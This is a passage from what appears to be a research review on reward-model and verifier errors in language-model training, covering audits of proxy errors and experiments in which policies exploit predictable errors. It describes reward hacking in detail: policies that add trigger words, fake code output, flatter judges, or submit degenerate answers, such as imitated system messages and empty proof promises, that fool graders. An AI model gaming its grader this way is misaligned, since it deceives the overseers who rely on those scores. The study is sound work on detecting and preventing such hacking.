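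If a predictor fails to forecast a proxy's errors, a stronger predictor or more data might still reveal a pattern. Simple predictors can be informative (linear ones forecast much of the error in feature dictionaries, as a later section describes), but a policy is usually a large language model that can produce far subtler patterns than a regression can detect. The policy also has more data, because it needs only the proxy's scores and may receive millions of them during training, while an auditor pays for each trusted label and may have a few hundred.

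### Groups of similar errors

The auditors above need a numerical description of each input, and they produce a formula. To find out what the errors have in common, people can use slice discovery, which searches for groups of similar inputs on which a model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) cites a typical case, in which networks detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Patients being treated usually have a chest drain, so the networks learned to rely on the drain, and they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet.

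Domino takes labelled inputs and the model's predictions on them. It first turns each input into a list of numbers, using a network trained to give an image and its caption similar numbers. It then uses a mixture model to group inputs that are alike both in content and in the kind of mistake the tested model makes. Finally, it compares each group's average with the numbers for thousands of phrases and describes the group with the closest phrase, such as "skies without birds".

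To test how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had a known group on which the model did badly because the group was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels or broke a correlation that held elsewhere. Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. That seems right, since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known groups. An auditor who finds no bad slice in a reward model therefore has only weak evidence that none exists.

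An auditor tends to work better when a separate network encodes the inputs than when it uses the audited model's own activations, even though the model bases its decisions on those activations. In the Domino tests on trained photograph classifiers, using the model's activations lowered the share of a slice's ten top-ranked members that belonged to the true group by nearly 15 percentage points. Kim and colleagues saw a smaller difference in the same direction. The remaining error for dark-skinned women was 12.5% with the separate encoding, and 13.6% or 17.0% with the face classifier's last two layers, depending on the layer. A likely reason is that a network discards information it does not use, which may include the property that explains its errors. In the Domino tests, most of the disadvantage disappeared when a model had come to rely on a misleading cue such as the chest drain, because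 its activations then had to represent the cue.

Newer methods try to make the groups easier to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base their decision on them. It clusters errors by the concepts that contribute most to them, and names the concepts responsible for each cluster. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person check whether particular examples belong to a suspected group, and uses each answer to choose what to ask next. Its experiments use toxicity classifiers, which are similar to the safety filters used on chatbots.

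### Long lists of candidate features

An auditor who already suspects certain features can compare error rates with and without each one. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, did this for a language model that had to find codes in linked tables. The model was wrong 65% of the time when a question required three lookups to get from a project to its code, compared with 7.5% when it required one.

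Few patterns are that strong, and an auditor who tries many features and reports the best can mistake chance for a pattern. Of 100 features unrelated to the errors, about five will pass a test at the 5% level. Repantis and colleagues looked at 34 properties of the questions in a public benchmark. One appeared to lower the error rate by 36 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.008, but on fresh questions the difference was 5 points.

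Two safeguards reduce false findings when many properties are tested. The first is to shuffle each property's yes/no values across the examples many times, measure how large a difference arises by chance, and set the threshold for the real properties from that. The second is to confirm each property that passes on examples that weren't used to select it. In simulations with 41 properties and no real pattern, the first safeguard alone produced at least one false finding 23% of the time, and adding the second cut this to 8.5%. Replacing the first safeguard with a standard alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, lowered these rates to 4.6% and 1.4%. The procedure ranks the p-values of all L properties from smallest to largest and accepts the first r, where r is the largest number for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/L. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false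 findings among the accepted properties at or below q.

A cautious test can miss real differences. With between 55 and 80 examples in each half of the data, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. Their audits of two public benchmarks confirmed no pattern, but they point out that this does not show that the errors are random. Finding a trigger like the one in the worked example, where the gap was 25 points, takes hundreds of trusted labels.

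A regression can test a reward model on many features at once. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used 160,800 pairs of dialogues, each labelled with the one a person preferred, and two small open reward models, only one of which had been trained on that dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features: two intended values (helpfulness and harmlessness) and 17 "spoilers", such as eloquence, that the reward model was not supposed to learn. *SEAL* then computed three quantities.

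A feature's imprint is how many points the reward rises when the feature is present, with the prompt and the other features held fixed. Training on the dataset raised harmlessness's imprint from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered eloquence's from 1.40 to 0.81. So the reward model learned what its developers wanted, but it still rewarded eloquence.

The reward model preferred the dialogue that the person had rejected in 26% of pairs, a share called alignment resistance. In a further regression, these disagreements were partly predictable. They were more likely when the rejected reply was eloquent or harmless, and when the one the person preferred was, for instance, sexually explicit.

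The robustness test uses another language model to rewrite the text in a different tone without changing its meaning. After the rewrite, agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new disagreement by 12 to 13%.

These features came from a list that people and a language model drew up beforehand. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that step. They show a language model batches of training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. After removing broken and duplicate patterns, they use labelled data to test whether each remaining pattern predicts a label, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and retest the survivors on held-out data. Because the patterns are code, anyone can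 rerun them exactly. The search will miss any pattern that no short program can express, such as a tone of false modesty.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to RewardBench2, a collection of preference comparisons for testing reward models. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. Markdown headings helped to predict which reply was better in the section on factual accuracy, as did a teacher-like opening in the mathematics section. In a section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates survived. Ravuru and Srivastava describe some of these findings as known biases of reward models, but the test doesn't support that description because it involved no reward model. The search compared features with the benchmark's own labels, and a refusal may simply be the right answer to a dangerous request. Finding a reward model's errors would require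 running the same search on its residuals.

### Changing one feature at a time

A feature that reliably predicts a proxy's errors may not cause them. If long replies tend to contain invented references, and a judge wrongly rewards those references, length will predict the judge's errors, but a policy that only writes longer replies will gain nothing. To find out what a policy could exploit, the auditor has to change the feature, keep everything else the same and score the reply again.

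UNMASK includes a test of whether a text classifier relies on a pattern that predicts a label. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. In a manual audit of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the label the pattern predicts falls by enough after the edits, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern.

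Two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were tested after being trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on a pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten. For film reviews, the search found ten words or patterns in each of two datasets that strongly predicted whether a review was favourable. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and removing them had no significant effect on the classifier. Treating each correlation with the labels as a warning would have given 30 warnings in all. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the edits usually removed them together, so the measured effect of any one pattern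 is an upper limit.

A language model asked to make a reply longer will also change its vocabulary and rhythm, and those changes may also affect the reward model's score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. A language model first rewrites the reply with more of the feature being tested, then rewrites that version with less of it. The method compares these two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. Because both texts have been rewritten by a model, the unintended changes should largely cancel.

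Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test reward models and AI judges on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature they took 100 questions and made a pair of replies to each, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people then judged each pair, and the majority decided. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the reply with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for the majority of people. Then

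skew = average of mᵢ, and miscalibration = average of |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the model picks the reply with the feature, and miscalibration is how often its pick differs from people's. On average, the models' picks differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, since people liked the lists too. AI judges picked the flattering reply 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

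Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two replies correlates with the choice between them. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Training a policy on such a model would push it towards features that people slightly dislike. The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of the comparisons used to train the reward models, annotators choosing between a formatted reply and a plain one picked the formatted one 65.5% of the time. When only one reply contained jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time, which is close to indifference, so the reward models apparently turned a slight tendency into a strong one.

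Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model and people disagree, doesn't show whether the model favors a feature more than people do. If the model and a group of people each pick the flattering reply in 60 of 100 pairs, they can still disagree on as many as 80 pairs. Flattery doesn't explain that disagreement, and adding more of it wouldn't earn the policy any undeserved reward on average. The better measure of a predictable error is the model's skew minus people's, which is the mean residual on these pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, but chose the flattering reply slightly less often than people did. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained them on examples that marked the biased reply as worse, average miscalibration over the five features fell to 32.5%. For flattery it rose to 44.4%, because the training discouraged flattery in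 models that weren't biased toward it.

Someone has to think of the five features before they can be tested. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) instead trains a language model to propose features. The model reads two replies that a reward model has scored and suggests behaviours that might explain the difference, such as restating the user's situation. A second model adds each suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both again. A suggestion succeeds if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues use the successes and failures to train the first model further.

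On one reward model, 48.44% of the trained explainer's suggestions succeeded in both directions, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o and 21.05% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, and any movement in the right direction counted, about 25% would succeed. So the explainer has learned something about the reward model, but an auditor should expect about half of its plausible explanations to fail. Some of the failures may come from the rewriting, since a clumsy edit can lower a reply's score even when it adds a behaviour the model rewards.

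He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by another reward model to identify six behaviours that might let a policy gain reward without improving its answers. These were padding, polished and prestigious language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, sounding decisive, and quoting precise levels of uncertainty. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they did not ask people to judge the edited replies. Rescoring can show that a behaviour raises the reward, but whether the rise is an error depends on how much the behaviour improves the reply. Using the same method, they found that the reward model favours direct answers and ordered steps, which most readers would want. Stating a level of uncertainty can also be useful if it is accurate. As a partial check, He and colleagues retrained the reward model to resist the six behaviours, and its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from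 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the right behaviours.

### Labels that share the proxy's mistakes

All these tests depend on the trusted labels. If the labels contain the same mistake as the proxy, the residual is zero where it should be large, and no predictor can detect the mistake.

The data in *SEAL* show how easily this can happen. GPT-4 Turbo marked the features and, in effect, also gave a preference on each pair where it saw a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Of these pairs, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of those where both reward models also agreed with it, but on only 34% of those where both reward models disagreed with it. An auditor who had used GPT-4 Turbo for the trusted labels, which is cheaper than paying people, would have marked the reward models correct on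 most of the pairs where they disagreed with the human choice.

It is hard to say who was right. Revel and colleagues found that many pairs were nearly indistinguishable, and GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of them as no different, so some of the human choices were probably careless. Alternatively, language models may share a standard of helpfulness that differs from people's, which would make agreement between two of them weak evidence that either is correct. Agreement rates alone cannot separate these explanations. An auditor can have experts examine a random sample of the disputed pairs, with time to check facts and without knowing who preferred which response. Adding some undisputed pairs can reveal mistakes that everyone shares.

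Human labels can also share a proxy's mistakes. If hurried annotators prefer confident replies, a reward model trained on their choices will score those replies higher. If similar annotators then supply the trusted labels under similar time pressure, the audit measures how closely the reward model copied the annotators. It doesn't test for the regular errors that people themselves make, which are the concern in Yudkowsky's item 20.

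### Outputs unlike the audit set

An audit describes the proxy's errors only on the outputs it included. The feature that matters most may be rare in those outputs, or may relate differently to people's preferences there. Bharadwaj and colleagues found such a difference between ordinary training data and their edited pairs. The correlation between list formatting and preferences was substantially higher in the edited pairs, and the correlation for jargon was lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when nothing else differs. A feature's value in one set of outputs may therefore not carry over to another, including the outputs of a policy that uses the feature in every reply.

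A random audit may contain too few examples of a rare trigger to learn from. If one reply in a thousand contains a phrase that the proxy greatly overrates, a random audit of 1,000 replies will contain about one example. The auditor can instead run best-of-n selection with n = 100 on 1,000 prompts and get trusted labels only for the winners. If replies with the phrase reliably win, the phrase will appear in nearly 10% of the winners, or about 95 of them. This requires the same number of trusted labels, plus 99,000 more replies that only the proxy has to score.

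This brings the audit distribution closer to what selection would produce, but the replies still come from the starting policy. A trained policy may combine tricks or write things the starting policy would not produce in a million attempts. Repeating the audit during training helps, but it requires new trusted labels each time, because an audit on fixed data cannot certify even that a known error has been repaired, as a proof discussed later shows.

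## Training on verifiers with random and with predictable errors

Finding a verifier's errors is hard, but experimenters can instead add errors to a verifier that is always right. They make some of its verdicts wrong by a known rule, train a policy on the altered verdicts, and track the policy's true accuracy with the original verifier. If predictable errors are a sign of exploitability, this policy should end up less accurate than one trained on a verifier that makes at least as many errors at random.

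### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to training with GRPO. The outcome depends mainly on the factor by which, as mentioned earlier, such errors scale the training signal. In statistics it is known as Youden's index:

J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate) − (false-rejection rate).

J is also the share of right answers the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. J is negative if the verifier passes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

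On a given prompt, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is a learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. As long as J is positive, more random errors mean slower training but the same final accuracy.

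Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests and measured what share of new problems the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
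| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change at J = 0 is as sharp as the theory predicts. The policies with a positive J had not caught up with the cleanly trained policy after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they eventually would.

With J at 0.3 in both cases, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but by those formulas the verifier that never rejects a right answer should do better, and it did worse. What happens early in training seems to explain the result better. On a prompt where 13% of answers are right, rewards vary much more when the verifier passes 70% of the wrong answers than when it fails 70% of the right ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards,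 σ, so the signal J/σ is less than half as large with false acceptances.

### Where the tolerance runs out

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every right answer to a flipped question scored 0 and every wrong one scored 1. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when half the questions were flipped, as expected at J = 0.

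In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead gave a fraction of a point for stock phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, which makes the 72.0% less impressive, because most of the gain from 5% didn't require knowing which answers were right. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training, and that rewarding the habit was enough to bring it out.

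The phrase reward also makes a predictable error, since it gives credit to wrong answers that contain the right words. Accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy kept revisiting its reasoning from new angles, which earned phrase reward without triggering a penalty for repetition, and ran out of space before giving an answer.

Not every model tolerates random errors this well. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell to 0% on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. They think the model is too weak at reasoning for the result to matter much. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that the effect of random rewards depends on prior ability. Random rewards did not improve Llama on mathematics, but they sometimes helped either model family on tasks it was already good at.

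Qwen may also be robust because it had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, and it improved clearly with correct rewards but little or not at all with random or incorrect ones.

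El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty on drift, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, even if J is positive. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so training for longer doesn't recover the lost accuracy. For example, if a policy starts with 20% right answers and the penalty strength is 1, their formula puts its final accuracy at about 68% with a perfect verifier, but about 45% with one that misjudges a random fifth of both right and wrong answers.

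*Checking the Checkers* reports that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. Part of that loss may come from the training setup, which left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Predictable errors on an arithmetic task

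Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between random and predictable errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark perfectly. In each of 500 training steps, a model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions.

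Each training run used a verifier altered in one way. In some runs, the verifier made random errors at a fixed rate. In others, it wrongly accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, or any answer containing a chosen word. In still others, it rejected correct answers because of their format. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
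|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
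| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Egashira and colleagues divide the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy lags behind clean training but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. Random errors caused delays, though OLMo remained well behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Predictable false acceptances caused the plateaus and collapses. These outcomes held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, except that one plateau run declined slightly late in training. They also held in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

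These results strongly support the warning, at least for this task. A verifier that passed half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while one that passed answers containing "Certainly" lowered it by 21. The initial error rate did not predict the damage, since a verifier could ruin a policy even when it passed very few wrong answers at the start.

The plateaus occur because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group passes. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50.

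A model also keeps more of its ability when training plateaus than when it collapses. With 16 attempts per question, the Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% for the cleanly trained policy. The policy trained with "python" solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

### Why one keyword ruined the policy and another only stalled it

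Each policy learned the behaviour that usually goes with the keyword its verifier rewarded, rather than just adding the keyword to an otherwise unchanged answer. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure how well that behaviour fits the task with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t,

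C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain t,

where A\*(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from the perfect verifier. For example, suppose one of four answers to a question is right. Its advantage is about +1.7, and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong one, its average is about +0.6. If it appears in two wrong answers, the average is −0.6.

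They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase that appeared in 5 to 15% of the starting model's answers. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |
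| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | To repeat the instructions and never answer |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

When conditional advantage is positive, answers with the trigger are right more often than average, so training makes both the trigger and correct arithmetic more common. Training stalls once nearly every answer contains the trigger.

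When it is negative, answers with the trigger compete with right answers. Both pass, as in the earlier keyword example, and training favours whichever the policy already writes more often. "Reason step by" was common enough to win. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and right answers displaced it. With only one run per phrase, the boundary between these outcomes is hard to locate exactly.

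The outcome also depends on how reliably the verifier accepts the trigger. When the verifier passed answers with "python" 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A simple explanation is that at 50% a wrong answer with the trigger earns half a point on average, while a right answer earns a full point. Lower acceptance also reduces the trigger's exposure, meaning how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it. *Checking the Checkers* instead attributes the result to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be right, because conditional advantage is calculated from the perfect verifier's scores and doesn't change with the acceptance rate.

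An error that badly harms one policy's training can leave another's unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" on these questions, so it trained as if the verifier were perfect. When the word was "Certainly" instead, it stalled at a much lower level than the base models did. It could already write many right answers without the word, so learning to use it did little to improve its arithmetic.

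Some predictable errors are also hard to exploit because the policy has difficulty producing the trigger. When the verifier passed any answer whose length fell in a certain range, the policies mostly failed to learn to write answers of that length. The verifier usually kept passing fewer than 30% of wrong answers, and training was only delayed. Wider ranges, and ranges around the model's natural answer length, were easier to exploit and brought training closer to a plateau.

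### Why a smaller error region did more harm

A verifier that accepts approximate answers normally allows errors in both directions. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range, so that besides exact answers the verifier passed only those that were slightly too high, or only those that were slightly too low. This one-sided verifier makes fewer errors on the starting policy's answers than the two-sided one, but training with it led to worse accuracy, especially for OLMo.

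Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided region pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers scatter a few units around whatever value it aims at. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 gives the policy the best chance of passing. If it accepts only 100 to 110, about half of the answers aimed at 100 are too low and fail, while nearly all of those aimed at 105 pass, so the policy gets more reward by aiming too high.

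A two-sided region isn't always safe either. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already produce nearly correct answers, collapsed at almost every tolerance Egashira and colleagues tried.

### Why false rejections mostly cause delay

If a verifier's only errors are rejections of correct answers, every answer it accepts is correct, so a policy can raise its score only by giving correct answers in a form the verifier accepts. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject correct answers containing the marker that opens a displayed formula, the policies dropped the marker and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before.

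Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it failed almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo kept using English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models exploited a predictable pattern in the verifier's errors, but they still had to get the sums right.

False rejections can do lasting harm when the verifier accepts none of the ways the policy can give a right answer. For example, if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject. Ordinary false rejections also do harm. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a model trained on a rule-based mathematics checker scored 51.8, and 54.5 when a second model corrected the checker's false rejections.

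### Occasional use of a perfect verifier

Because perfect checking usually takes a lot of resources, Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough. They trained mostly on the flawed verifier and switched to the perfect one at regular intervals.

For errors that normally caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", this only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required using the perfect verifier every second step.

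In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then passed everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. Developers who used this method would get an accurate policy that still triggered the error. If they later went back to the flawed verifier alone, it would not detect a decline in accuracy.

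### Wrong reference answers

Some errors depend on the question and not on what the policy writes. For example, an answer key may have the wrong answer to question 12. An auditor who knows which questions are affected can predict these errors, but the policy doesn't control which questions it gets.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the data behind earlier work suggesting that wrong answer keys hardly matter, even if every answer in them is wrong. The "wrong" answers were Qwen2.5-Math-7B outputs that a checker had marked incorrect. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they excluded 16.4% of the examples, most of them because the supposedly wrong answer was right. The original answer key sometimes listed only one of several valid answers, and the checker sometimes failed to recognize an equivalent form.

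They then trained the same Qwen model on the 12,769 problems that remained. Its accuracy on three sets of benchmarks was 8.5 to 10 points lower when every reference answer was wrong than when the answers were correct. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

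The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones, so the worse run would have looked better to someone watching only the reward. The model reproduced the wrong references easily because they were mistakes it already tended to make.

The verifier fails every right answer to these questions and passes a particular wrong one, so J is negative on each question and the theory predicts that the policy will get worse on them. The damage to new questions was limited, probably because each wrong answer fitted only its own question, leaving no common trigger that could carry over to new ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a similar method, replacing the reference with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all references were corrupted, while Llama models often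 earned high rewards in training but did worse on new data.

Human mistakes can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics by estimating a reward model's two error rates and adjusting the training signal to correct for them. Zhu and Kang tried the same type of correction on wrong references, using the true error rate, but found no consistent improvement. Such methods assume that errors are equally likely on every question, but the errors from the wrong references were concentrated on particular questions.

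### Leaky unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unintended errors. MBPP is a widely used collection of small Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that pass the original tests. Zhang trained two sets of policies on the same 250 tasks, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the extra ones, with five seeds each.

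The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, however, the group trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long.

Zhang could predict these errors quite well before training. The starting model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that were false acceptances. On tasks that Zhang's check had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the others.

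The policies still had little to exploit. The errors depended on gaps in each task's tests, and a wrong program that passed through a gap in one task's tests didn't help with the next task. In the most affected task, all 55 programs confirmed wrong were different. The untrained models were already producing the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests were selecting mistakes the models already made and that training wasn't teaching them new ones.

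When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were false acceptances, so training rewarded only errors. A larger model or one trained for longer might exploit these errors more than Zhang's policies did, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The leak was also smaller than it first appeared, because only about half of the false acceptances were confirmed to be wrong programs. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests or from time limits. Two other model families showed the same concentration of errors on leaky tasks.

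### How far the evidence reaches

*Checking the Checkers* finds the same broad pattern across 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that a policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and errors tied to particular questions cause gradual losses or none.

The damaging cases include verifiers with flaws that nobody introduced on purpose. In one study in the survey, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers with a promising opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs were eventually the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the verifier accepted. The other five didn't collapse, so whether a policy finds an existing error can depend on chance.

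Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and mathematics was the most common task. This limits the evidence because Qwen and Llama models often responded differently to the same errors, and some Qwen models may have seen the test problems before. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues included a second model family, but they used one arithmetic task and chose the triggers themselves. For agents that carry out long tasks, *Checking the Checkers* found audits of the verifiers but no studies of training a policy on them.

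## Forecasting which error a policy will exploit first

A language model that grades answers can have many predictable errors, but a policy trained on its grades may exploit only one or two. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can forecast before training which error the policy will exploit first. Their forecast combines a fact about the grader with one about the policy.

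### Exposure

Training can reinforce an error only when the policy produces the trigger and the proxy accepts it. The forecast therefore uses exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces the trigger multiplied by how often the proxy accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply exposure by 256, the number of answers their policy generates in each training step, to get the expected number of falsely accepted answers per step.

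Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer, and the triggers were degenerate answers that contained no mathematics. The table shows two runs, each with two rival triggers.

| Run | Trigger | Share of answers | Share accepted | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that an advanced method has confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Promise of a proof, with no proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
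| B | Promise of a proof, with no proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

For the first row, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. In both runs, the policy first exploited the trigger with the higher exposure. An auditor would have picked the wrong trigger in run A by looking only at the judge, and in run B by looking only at the policy.

### Seven judges and 36 runs

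The seven judges were open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 families of degenerate answers, including stray symbols, random characters, bare verdicts, instructions to the grader and opening phrases with nothing after them. They submitted a typical answer from each family to every judge as the solution to each of 471 problems, and recorded how often the judge accepted it.

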